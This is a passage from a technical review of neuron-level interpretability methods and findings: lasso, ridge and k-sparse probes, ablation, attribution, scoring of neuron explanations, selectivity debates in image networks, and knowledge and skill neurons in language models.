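Real neurons are rarely identical, and a small difference between two of them is enough to make one split of the weight best under the lasso. If the second neuron's activation is always 1% larger than the first's, the weights with the smallest L1 penalty are (0, 0.99), because the second neuron needs slightly less weight for the same effect. The weights with the smallest L2 penalty are about (0.495, 0.500). So the lasso would assign the concept to one neuron and ridge would assign it to two, from the same activations. Rescaling all neurons to the same spread before training would remove this difference, and Sajjad and colleagues mention a recommendation to do so.

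Researchers use an L1 penalty to find focused neurons and an L2 penalty to find group neurons. Dalvi and colleagues used elastic net, which Sajjad and colleagues describe as accounting for both kinds. Durrani and colleagues also chose it, reasoning that neurons work in groups. But for the two identical neurons, the labels "focused" and "group" would describe only the penalty used.

The effect is smaller when neurons are uncorrelated. Zou and Hastie's formulas then rank them in the same order whichever penalty one uses. Suppose two uncorrelated neurons would have weights of 0.9 and 0.3 without a penalty. A ridge penalty of strength 1 halves both, to 0.45 and 0.15. A lasso penalty of strength 1 subtracts 0.5 from each and stops at zero, which leaves 0.4 and 0. Both penalties rank the same neuron first, but the number of neurons with nonzero weight still depends on the penalty.

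Language models seem to have many correlated neurons. Sajjad and colleagues cite an estimate that 85% of the neurons in some pretrained models are redundant. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023), Fan, Dalvi and colleagues compared the top 10 to 50 neurons that different methods chose for parts of speech in BERT. Lasso and elastic net shared up to 64% of their neurons, but ridge shared at most 29% with any other method, so using only ridge would have given a largely different list of neurons for "noun" or "verb". Randomly chosen neurons shared less than 3%. They kept the strength of each penalty at 0.01, so the overlaps might differ with other settings.

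A large weight in one lasso probe is weak evidence that a neuron is focused. An easy check is to remove the neuron and retrain the probe. If the accuracy hardly falls, other neurons carry the concept too. Testing whether the neuron also responds to other concepts requires probes for those concepts.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes "k-sparse" probes, which limit the number of neurons directly by reading only k of them. With k = 1, training the probe means finding the best single neuron. If accuracy jumps when k goes from 1 to 5, the concept is spread over several neurons, or at least no single neuron carries all of it. This is probably the cleanest way to test for that with a linear probe. But finding the best set requires shortcuts, since a layer of 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs and about 2.2 trillion sets of five. A linear probe also can't solve the exclusive-or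 case, however many neurons it reads.

### Choosing neurons in turn

A Gaussian probe fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations of all neurons together for each value of the concept. Researchers can get the distribution for any subset by leaving out the other neurons. This lets them test many subsets after training the probe once, whereas a linear probe must be retrained for each subset.

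Researchers can't test every possible set of neurons, so they usually build one greedily. They take the most informative single neuron, then the neuron that adds most to it, and so on. Choosing ten neurons out of 768 this way takes 7,635 tests. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this procedure considers every set of size one but a shrinking share of larger sets, so it becomes more likely to miss the best set as the size grows.

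A Gaussian probe with a separate distribution for each value of the concept can recognise the exclusive-or pair, because the two activations rise and fall together when the concept is absent and move in opposite directions when it is present. But neither neuron is informative alone, so nothing leads the greedy search to select the first one, and it would probably never find the pair.

The method also assumes that activations have a roughly bell-shaped distribution. If an informative neuron's activations are distributed differently, adding that neuron may not improve the probe's predictions, so the search can miss it.

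### Grouping neurons without labels

With clustering, researchers group the neurons first and look for concepts afterwards. One version computes the correlation between every pair of neurons and merges the most similar ones step by step, so the neurons in a group are mostly redundant copies of each other. The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, because too few will combine dissimilar neurons and too many will separate similar ones. Someone then has to examine each cluster and decide what concept, if any, it represents.

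Matrix factorisation allows a neuron to belong to more than one group. The activations form a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each word or image region, and the method approximates this table with a few basic patterns:

| Neuron | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Made up of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 × pattern A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 × pattern A |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 × pattern B |
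| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | pattern A + pattern B |

Here pattern A is (1, 0, 1) and pattern B is (0, 1, 1). Neurons 1, 2 and 4 form one group, and neurons 3 and 4 form another. Ordinary clustering would have to put neuron 4 in only one of them. The researcher again chooses the number of patterns, and in practice the method usually describes a single input rather than the network's general behaviour. Sajjad and colleagues knew of only one application to language models, in a blog post.

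Another approach compares separately trained networks. Dalvi and colleagues looked for neurons whose activations correlate with those of neurons in other networks trained for the same task, because they expected anything important to appear in several of them. Sajjad and colleagues describe a variant that tries to predict one neuron's activation from all the neurons of another network. This can show that a single neuron in one network corresponds to a group of neurons in another. In that case, whether a concept has one neuron or several may be due to chance in training.

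### Removing neurons and tracing their effects

All of these methods look for information in the activations, whereas ablation tests whether the network depends on that information. In principle, ablation can find any group of neurons that the network depends on. To find the group behind the drawer agent's pulling movement, one would remove every possible set of neurons in turn and look for the smallest set whose removal stops the pulling.

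With 20 neurons there are about a million sets. With the 768 neurons in one hidden layer there are about 10²³¹. Cleverer algorithms don't escape this in general, because the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is both exact and reasonably fast in every case. (The same is true of finding the most informative set of k neurons for a probe.)

Sajjad and colleagues list several approximations, any of which can miss the right set of neurons. The simplest removes one neuron at a time, which misses redundant copies. Beam search builds larger sets from promising smaller ones, so it also misses the copies if no single removal has any effect. A third approach clusters similar neurons and removes each cluster as a whole. This should find the copies, but not a group whose members behave differently. A fourth trains a model to learn which neurons to remove.

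Researchers often choose the group by matching and use ablation only to test it. Feucht and Bau describe an experiment in which researchers took a network that generates pictures of churches, matched neurons to trees, and set twenty of those neurons to zero. More than half of the tree pixels disappeared. This shows that the twenty neurons together matter for trees, but not that all twenty are necessary or that no smaller set would have the same effect.

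Attribution estimates each neuron's contribution without removing it. A common version, integrated gradients, raises the activation in small steps from zero to its actual value. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron, and it adds up the results. For an activation a and an output F,

contribution = a × (average sensitivity of F to the neuron on the way from 0 to a).

The contribution attributed to a neuron can depend on what the other neurons do while its activation is raised. Suppose that the output is the sum of two neurons' activations but can't exceed 1, and that both activations are 1. Removing either neuron doesn't change the output, and neither does raising one from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 1, so that neuron's contribution is 0. If both rise together from 0, the output grows until each reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, so each neuron's contribution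 is 0.5. Attribution can assign contributions to redundant neurons, but only if it varies them together. Even then, it gives a separate number for each neuron and doesn't identify which neurons belong together.

Attribution also explains an output, which may not correspond to a concept. Sajjad and colleagues describe a study of factual knowledge that avoided this problem by treating each possible answer as a concept. For the drawer agent, attribution could identify neurons that contribute to moving the arm back, but it would take another method to find out whether they encode "the gripper has hold of the handle".

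### When the test favours the method

Most papers check a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top few. Antverg and Belinkov noticed that the probe is often the same one that produced the ranking, so good accuracy might come from good neurons or just from a good probe. To separate the two, they ranked the neurons of a multilingual version of BERT with a linear probe, a Gaussian probe and Probeless. They added the reverse of each ranking and a random one, for a total of seven. They tested every ranking with the linear and the Gaussian probe, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

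In almost half of the combinations, all the rankings beat the random order, which beat all the reversed rankings, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked neurons, and in other cases the linear probe had the same kind of advantage over the Gaussian. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe often did better with the Gaussian method's selection than with its own.

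Part of the explanation is that a probe can memorise labels. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and found that the Gaussian probe learned these labels better than the linear one did, relative to its accuracy on the real ones. Fan and colleagues later showed that the choice of neurons may matter little. A linear probe trained to recognise parts of speech in BERT reached 81% accuracy with 30 random neurons and 92% with 100, where guessing would give 50%. With the 100 neurons ranked highest by the ridge method, it reached 98%.

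Antverg and Belinkov then asked whether the model uses the neurons that a method selects. Ablation was little help, because they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero without changing the model's output. Instead, they shifted neurons from their average value for one label towards their average for another, with larger shifts for higher-ranked neurons. A successful shift changes only the label, for example turning a Spanish word from masculine to feminine. Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for gender in layer 2 did this in 37% of predictions, while 49% of predictions were wrong in some way. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero changed the gender in 0% of predictions and caused errors in 1%.

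An ablation that has no effect is poor evidence that a neuron is irrelevant, because zero may be an ordinary value for that neuron, or later layers may compensate for it.

Probeless usually did worse than the other two methods when Antverg and Belinkov tested the neurons with probes, but in most cases it did best when they shifted the neurons. In the Spanish example, the linear method reached 29% with 50 neurons, and the Gaussian method reached 25% with 80. They conclude that the information a layer encodes is not the same as the information the model uses. That seems right, but the shifting test is biased toward Probeless. Probeless picks the neurons with the largest difference between average activations, and the shift moves each neuron in proportion to that same difference, so the neurons Probeless picks also move the most.

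Fan and colleagues tried to avoid favouring any method by counting how often different methods choose the same neurons. Probeless also did best on this measure. But agreement is only indirect evidence, because several methods can share a mistake, and a method that found a new set of neurons would get a low score.

### Sanity checks for explanations

The scores themselves can also be faulty. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the example of a neuron that is active only for pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron is active on the first three. They compare four explanations:

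| Explanation | Recall: share of active images that fit it | Precision: share of fitting images on which the neuron is active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" is too general but has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" are too specific but have perfect precision. Only IoU identifies "pet" as the best match. A common practice is to check whether a description fits the inputs that most activate a neuron, which measures only recall.

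Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The missing labels test takes a good explanation of a neuron and deletes half of the concept's labels at random. The extra labels test adds random false labels until the concept has twice as many. In both cases the explanation has become worse, so its score should fall. They tried 18 scores on neurons from vision and language models and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001. These are some of the results:

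| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. To pass, a score had to fall more than 90% of the time in both tests and in simulations with ideal neurons. Only five passed: IoU, the closely related F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is much the same as average precision. The version in which the neuron's activations predict the concept seems to be the one called "inverse", and its result was borderline.

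The main reason for failure is that most concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and the concept matches it perfectly. Deleting five labels creates five errors, so accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95%. Adding ten false labels instead lowers the AUC by the same small amount, because the other 9,980 inputs without the concept are still labelled correctly. The IoU falls to 0.5 in both cases. The difference in average activation also barely changes when half the labels are deleted, because the average over the inputs that are still labelled stays about the same and the few that lost their labels hardly change the average over everything else.

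Probeless uses this last score, but the result doesn't directly count against Probeless, because the tests vary the concept for a given neuron, while Probeless compares neurons for a given concept. The result does count against using the score to decide whether a description of a neuron is right. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a 2025 survey by Feldhus and Kopf, lists three studies from the same year that evaluate descriptions with AUC, the difference in average activation, or both.

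Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient. Both tests start from a good explanation and damage it, so they don't check whether an unrelated explanation gets a low score. For example, when the neuron that is active 90% of the time is paired with an unrelated formula that is true of 90% of inputs, IoU is 0.82, F1 and cosine similarity are both 0.9, and only correlation is zero. Correlation also ranked the correct concept above incorrect ones most reliably when Oikarinen and colleagues compared the scores on neurons whose concepts they already knew, such as those in a network's final layer.

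This matters for trained agents because a good agent succeeds most of the time. If the drawer agent succeeds in 90% of its episodes, any neuron active in 90% of them has an IoU with success of at least 0.8, whatever it encodes.

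## What has been found in vision and language models

Researchers have mostly looked for focused and group neurons in networks that recognise images or process text. In both kinds of network, they have found single neurons that respond to recognisable things, such as airplanes or the months of the year. They disagree about how exclusively these neurons respond to those things and how much a network depends on them.

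### Object detectors in image networks

*Network Dissection* (2017) found that single neurons in an image network matched more concepts than random mixtures of neurons did, whereas earlier work had found single neurons no easier to interpret. The researchers used a version of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise scenes. They counted how many different concepts had a matching channel among the 256 in the last convolutional layer, then rotated the axes of the layer's activation space at random and counted again. After the rotation, 80% fewer concepts had a match. Smaller rotations reduced the number less.

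As with the 45-degree turn of two neurons, the next layer could undo this rotation, so the rotated layer is just as useful for recognising scenes. The network's own axes line up with human concepts far more often than random axes do. This is good evidence that individual channels are worth examining, but a pass mark as low as 0.04 doesn't show that any channel responds only to its concept.

Paid raters also checked the automatic labels for channels that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The rate for automatic labels was lower there because the list of concepts had few good names for the simple patterns those channels detect.

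*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied the same matching to VGG-16, a deeper network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 channels in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One channel detected airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "hangar" and "runway". On photographs from a different collection, a threshold on this channel separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Other channels also detected airplanes, so the network might still recognise them if this one were removed.

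To find out what such channels do for the network, Bau and colleagues set some of them to zero and tested how well it could still tell ski resorts from other scenes:

| Channels removed | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
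| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four channels most important for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. "Ski resort" is therefore a grouped concept, and at least some channels in the group match simpler concepts. Across scenes, removing the 20 most important channels for a scene left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that scene. Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on one set of images and measured the loss of accuracy on another, so they did not just pick channels that happened to matter for the test images.

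The church experiment described earlier, in which zeroing 20 tree channels removed more than half of the tree pixels, comes from the same paper. Other objects stayed intact, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. The researchers also forced 20 door channels to be active at one spot. The network then drew a door if the spot was suitable, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. The door's size and style also depended on the location. These channels can therefore trigger a door, but the rest of the network also affects whether one appears and what it looks like.

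### Single channels and combinations

A match between a channel and a concept doesn't show how much of the concept the channel captures. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) asked whether a channel encodes a concept "fully", without needing other channels, and "exclusively", without encoding other concepts. For each of 1,189 concepts, they trained a probe on all the channels in a layer of AlexNet and compared it with the best single channel at recognising whether an image contained the concept. For 682 of the concepts, they could also test whether the channels located the concept in the image.

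In the last convolutional layer, the probe's combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 88% of concepts in recognition and 76% in location. A probe can always match the best single channel by giving every other channel a weight of zero, so it should do worse only when it has too few examples to learn from. That seems to be what happened. Of 133 concepts for which the probe did worse at recognition, 103 had at most 20 training images. The size of the advantage is therefore more informative than these percentages. For some colours, combinations did up to four times as well as single channels.

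Fong and Vedaldi then retrained the probe on only the channels with the largest weights, to see how many it needed. When the probe had to recognise a concept, its performance stopped improving by about 50 of the 256 channels for most categories, and by about 15 for scenes. When it had to locate the concept, performance peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

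The figure for colours may be partly an artefact of the method. In the location task, each channel counts as active at only 0.5% of positions, so 8 channels together cover at most 4%. Covering a colour that fills a tenth of all positions would take at least 20 channels, even if a single channel's activation followed that colour perfectly. The recognition task has no such threshold, so its numbers are probably a better guide.

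On exclusivity, Fong and Vedaldi describe a channel that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Like the tense neuron, it counts as focused or polysemantic depending on the list of concepts. They also found that about 15% of first-layer channels were each the best match for at least 20 concepts in the location task. But that layer has only 64 channels for 682 concepts, so the average channel had to be the best match for more than ten.

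### The dispute over selectivity

It is natural to assume that a neuron with a clear preference for one kind of image is especially important to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this. For each neuron, they found the class of images with the highest average activation and computed

selectivity = (average for that class − average for all other classes) ÷ (sum of the two averages).

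A neuron that is equally active for all classes has a selectivity of 0, and one active for a single class has a selectivity of 1. The researchers removed neurons one at a time and measured the damage to performance. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. The researchers concluded that a network may not need selective neurons to perform well.

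Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the damage that removing a unit does to particular classes. They removed an AlexNet channel that responded to beds. Overall accuracy on 365 kinds of place fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 200 test images per class, the overall loss is roughly 150 images out of 73,000, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 76 of them. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

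The worst-hit of 365 classes will always look worse than average, even if the damage is random, so these examples need a control. Zhou and colleagues ran one for groups of channels. Removing the five channels that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random channels made almost no difference.

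Zhou and colleagues point out that the two findings are compatible. A selective channel can be vital for a few classes yet barely affect the overall score. Similarly, a neuron that a robot arm needs only for pulling might hardly affect its average success over 50 tasks.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) raised a different objection in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They argued that many supposedly selective neurons are not very selective. They tested neurons in AlexNet on more than 700,000 photographs that it had classified correctly. One neuron looked like a detector for monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, and its selectivity by the formula above was 0.92. But the photographs included 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 were only 5% of them, and another 72 did not activate the neuron at all.

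The selectivity formula can give a high score to a neuron that stays inactive on most images of its class. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on 10% of butterfly images and on 0.5% of all other images, and 0 everywhere else. Its average activations are 0.1 and 0.005, so its selectivity is 0.095 / 0.105, or about 0.90. Gale and colleagues found selectivities above 0.9 in 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons they sampled from one layer.

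With a lower threshold the butterfly neuron detects most monarchs, but over 99% of the images above the threshold show something else. That figure makes the neuron look worse than it is, because monarchs are very rare in the collection. Even a detector that accepted 95% of monarchs and only 5% of other images would be wrong about 97% of the images it accepted. The airplane channel in VGG-16, which is 85.6% accurate on a balanced test, would do no better. If it is wrong equally often on airplanes and on other objects, and airplanes make up two of 1,000 equally common classes, about 99% of the images above its threshold are not airplanes. Whether accuracy on a balanced test or the share of false alarms on a realistic one is the fairer measure depends on what one wants the neuron for.

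Still, Gale and colleagues have a good case against the word "detector", because no neuron in their sample completely separated one class from the rest. They suggest that the butterfly neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. The neuron might be quite focused on that feature but still be a poor detector of butterflies.

Removing neurons from a finished network can't show whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added the average selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

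loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. In one network, reducing average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In another network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over two points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. A further check showed that the selectivity had mostly disappeared, rather than moved to directions between the axes as it would in a rotation.

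This shows that these networks can work without neurons devoted to a single output class. It is weaker evidence about concepts such as snow. A snow channel could help the network recognize ski resorts, glaciers and mountain huts, so it would be only modestly selective for any one class, and the penalty might have little effect on it. Bau and colleagues found that the channels that best matched concepts were important for many classes.

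A later paper, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), concludes that class selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the training data. It also cites a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks were more robust to images altered to fool them, while less selective networks were more robust to natural disturbances. Selectivity may therefore affect how a network learns and which inputs it fails on, even if it does not improve ordinary accuracy.

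### Groups and circuits as units of explanation

Two methods from 2025 start from groups of neurons. One of them, *NeurFlow*, represents each neuron by the image patches that activate it most. To explain one neuron, it looks for a small set of neurons in the layer below whose removal would change those patches the most, ranking the neurons with a version of integrated gradients and keeping the top few. It then clusters them by the visual features they share, and repeats the process layer by layer, starting from an output class.

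Researchers use groups of neurons because a polysemantic neuron is ambiguous on its own. For example, one neuron might be active for wheels and clocks, and another for wheels and coins. If both are active, the picture probably contains a wheel. NeurFlow proposes, as a hypothesis, that networks resolve ambiguity in roughly this way.

Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits*, trace paths through several layers for a single image. They start from neurons whose activation on that image is among the top 1% across all images. From each starting neuron, they add a neuron in the next layer if it passes two tests:

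1. Its activation falls sharply when the earlier neuron is set to zero.
2. The two neurons share enough of the images that activate them most.

The researchers repeat this step until no more neurons pass. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in the image network ResNet50, including ones they labelled "sky background", "flags" and "clock".

The second test keeps a circuit from drifting to unrelated concepts, which makes the circuit easier to interpret but also favours similar neurons. A concept that depends on a combination of dissimilar neurons, like the exclusive-or pair, would probably not form a circuit. Since each circuit grows from one neuron, the method works best when that neuron already has a fairly clear meaning. Kwon and colleagues zero only one neuron at a time, so they can miss a neuron's effect when other neurons duplicate its function.

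Both methods return groups by design. The fact that they find groups is therefore not evidence that the concepts need them.

### Letters, sentiment and months

Some of the most selective neurons on record come from small networks that remember words. Gale and colleagues describe experiments by their co-author Jeffrey Bowers and others on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. One unit responded more strongly to every word containing a j than to any word without one. Units this selective appeared only when the network had to remember several words at once, not when it learned them one at a time.

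Bowers and colleagues argue that overlapping patterns for several words would blend into an ambiguous mixture, as with the three concepts stored in two neurons. Giving each letter its own unit avoids this. But Gale and colleagues note that these networks were tiny compared with AlexNet, so the difference in size may also matter.

The best-known neuron in a language model responds to sentiment. Radford and colleagues reported it in 2017, in a recurrent network trained to predict text. Sajjad and colleagues note that Radford's probe used an L1 penalty, so a large weight on one neuron doesn't show that the network relied on that neuron alone. Donnelly and Roegiest later removed the neuron, and Leavitt and Morcos describe the effect on performance as equivocal. Sentiment is easy to read from the neuron, but other neurons may also encode it.

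The causal evidence is better for the tense neuron in a translation network. Researchers changed translations from the present to the past tense by changing the values of such neurons. They also found and manipulated neurons for gender and number.

Many other neurons in language models seem to have simple roles. Sajjad and colleagues list neurons that track a word's position in the sentence, neurons that are active inside quotation marks or brackets, and neurons for legal terms. Researchers found many of these by looking at the texts that activate a neuron most, the same kind of evidence that made the butterfly neuron look convincing.

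In the translation networks that Dalvi and colleagues studied, closed classes of words were concentrated in a few neurons. These are classes that a language rarely adds to, such as articles and the months of the year. Many more neurons were associated with open classes, which keep gaining members, such as nouns and words for events.

The contrast may come from how varied the words are and have little to do with whether the class is closed. There are only twelve months, and they appear in similar phrases, so a neuron needs to respond to only a few words. There are thousands of nouns, and they have much less in common. One could test this with a small set of related nouns, such as kitchen tools. If a few neurons are enough for those too, the variety of the words probably explains the contrast.

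Dalvi and colleagues also ranked neurons by their effect on translation, without reference to any concept. Sajjad and colleagues report that neurons for position, conjunctions and punctuation dominated the top of this ranking, and that removing the top neurons did more damage than removing those for word forms or meanings. Closed classes might matter more to the network, but part of the effect could come from their being concentrated in fewer neurons. If conjunctions depend on five neurons and nouns on 500, removing five neurons can leave the network unable to handle conjunctions but barely affect how it handles nouns, even if nouns are just as important.

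The number of neurons needed to represent the same property can also differ widely between models. Hennigen and colleagues (2020) compared fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, with BERT, whose numbers for a word change with the sentence. According to Sajjad and colleagues, two neurons in fastText were enough for any of the grammatical properties tested, while BERT needed up to 35 for the same performance. This may be because BERT has to represent a word's context as well as the word itself, which spreads the information over more neurons. The count for BERT could be somewhat too high, because the method chose neurons greedily and assumed that their activations follow a bell curve.

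The kind of neuron found also seems to depend on the layer's depth. Feucht and Bau describe a study by Wes Gurnee and others that used k-sparse probes on large language models. In the middle layers, the study found single neurons for broad features of the text, such as whether it is Python code. In the early layers, it found polysemantic neurons that responded to many different short phrases.

Larger models have more neurons for rare features, but they may also divide a concept more finely. A small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in computer code and shouting in online posts. A probe for "text in capitals" would then find a group of neurons in the large model, although each neuron could be focused on something narrower.

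### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2021) proposed that language models store facts, such as which city is the capital of a country, in the neurons of their feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to producing a fact, and these became known as knowledge neurons. The researchers could update or erase particular facts by changing these neurons.

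A neuron can contribute to a correct answer without storing the fact. For example, it might raise the probability of the word "Paris" in any text about France. Suppressing it would make the model fail on "The capital of France is", but also on sentences about the Louvre. To show that a neuron stores a fact, one has to check that editing the neuron leaves related facts intact and changes the model's answer even when the question is reworded.

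Niu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the knowledge neuron thesis is at best an oversimplification. They found that the methods used to edit facts could also change how a model handles certain linguistic patterns. In their view, feed-forward layers store complex patterns that do not amount to knowledge, and an explanation of how models recall facts must include other parts of the network, such as attention. Their objection concerns what the neurons represent, so small sets of neurons could still have large effects on the output.

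### Which concepts tend to be focused

Across these studies, narrow concepts with consistent signs, such as the months, an opening bracket or snow, tend to need few neurons. Broad concepts, such as nouns, and concepts made of several parts, such as ski resorts, tend to need more. The earlier figures from Durrani and colleagues fit this pattern, since parts of speech needed a much smaller share of neurons than the roles of words in a sentence.

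This is hard to turn into a rule, partly because the counts measure different things. In AlexNet, a probe for a scene stops improving at about 15 channels. In VGG-16, removing 20 channels brings accuracy on ski resorts close to chance. If a network had many redundant copies of a concept, a probe would need very few neurons to detect it, but very many would have to be removed to bring accuracy close to chance.

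Training also affects how widely a network spreads a concept. Some networks are trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step and so encourages the network to store information in several places. Sajjad and colleagues cite a study of GloVe, another model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. GloVe had specialised neurons for word frequency when trained without dropout, but spread that information more redundantly when trained with it. Among image networks, Fong and Vedaldi found that combining channels improved results two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels, but five- to sixfold in networks trained without them. Whether a concept is "focused" therefore depends on the network, and a neuron count from one model may not apply to another.

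The evidence is strongest for small groups in image classifiers, where researchers have removed the chosen channels and compared the damage with that from removing random ones. For language, the evidence for the contrast between closed and open classes comes mostly from probes, and it covers only how many neurons carry a concept, not whether those neurons respond to anything else. Where researchers have checked, most neurons did respond to other things. Sajjad and colleagues cite work that found only a few neurons exclusive to one concept, and in NeuronScope, Liu and colleagues found an average of more than two meanings per neuron in every model they sampled. Of the neurons described here, the letter units in Bowers's small memory networks come closest to the strict definition.

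## Skill neurons, from recognising a concept to performing a task

Saying that a neuron encodes a skill, the ability to do a task, is a bigger claim than saying it recognises a concept such as snow, tense or the letter j. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "skill neuron" for neurons whose activations predict the right answer in tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. By 2025 Lan and colleagues were using a close variant, "RL skill neurons", for agents. Recognising a concept is nearly the whole task for a language model that sorts reviews, but only a small part of the task for an agent that has to open a drawer.

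### Finding neurons that predict the answer

Wang and colleagues worked with RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Each of its 12 layers contains a feed-forward network with 3,072 hidden neurons, which makes 36,864 in total.

Their method relies on prompt tuning. They put 127 trainable vectors, called soft prompts, in front of each text, and trained only these vectors until the model filled a gap with the right label word, such as "Positive" or "Negative". RoBERTa computes activations at the prompt positions as it does for ordinary words. The activations there also depend on the rest of the text, so a neuron's activation at a prompt position varies from one review to the next.

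To rank the neurons for a task with two labels, Wang and colleagues went through these steps:

1. Average a neuron's activation at one prompt position over all the training texts. This is its baseline.
2. Treat any activation above the baseline as a prediction of "positive" and any other as "negative", and measure the accuracy (Acc) on a separate development set.
3. If the accuracy is below 50%, reverse the predictions, so that a neuron with low activations for positive reviews counts as much as one with high activations.
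4. Take the best of the 127 positions, repeat this for five separately trained sets of prompts, and average the results.

The outcome is the neuron's predictivity:

predictivity = average over 5 sets of prompts of [best over 127 positions of max(Acc, 1 − Acc)].

Suppose a neuron's activation is above its baseline for 900 of 1,000 positive reviews and 80 of 1,000 negative ones. If we classify a review as positive when the activation is above the baseline and negative otherwise, we get 900 + 920 = 1,820 of the 2,000 reviews right, an accuracy of 91%. The neurons with the highest predictivity are the skill neurons.

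For tasks with three labels, the researchers split the task into two yes-or-no questions and trained a small classifier on the best neuron for each. The table compares the accuracy of the top neurons with that of the whole prompt-tuned model. The last two columns show the results of the same search with random prompts, first in RoBERTa and then in a network with random weights.

| Task | Whole model | Top neuron or pair | Random prompts | Random network |
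|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2) | 91.8% | 91.6% | 78.1% | 52.8% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 91.6% | 92.0% | 76.7% | 58.0% |
| Sentiment of tweets, three labels | 70.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? Three labels (MNLI) | 76.8% | 74.7% | 39.8% | 32.2% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 85.7% | 86.0% | 69.5% | 54.3% |
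| News: business or sport | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.0% | 62.7% |
| Encyclopedia: company or athlete | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 60.9% |

On the five tasks with two labels, a single neuron is about as accurate as the whole model. Wang and colleagues call the performance comparable on all seven tasks, but that overstates the result for tweets, where the top pair of neurons reaches 56.0%. A random network reaches 48.3%, probably by giving the most common label every time.

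The researchers used the same development set to rank the neurons and to measure the top one's accuracy, which favours lucky neurons, but the effect is small here. The 36,864 neurons and 127 positions give about 4.7 million candidates. If all their predictions were coin tosses, the luckiest candidate would be right on roughly 52% of the 13,470 sentences in the SST-2 development set, far below the top neuron's 91.6%.

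Even with random prompts, which were not trained for the task, the search found a neuron with 78.1% accuracy on SST-2. Wang and colleagues infer that skill neurons arise when the model first learns language, and that prompt tuning mainly makes them easier to find.

They also checked whether the top SST-2 neuron simply detects sentiment keywords. It does not seem to, because the words most closely associated with it were not sentiment words. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with random label words, the neuron rankings stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.87 across tasks, so the neurons do more than prepare the model to output one particular word.

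### Disturbing the skill neurons
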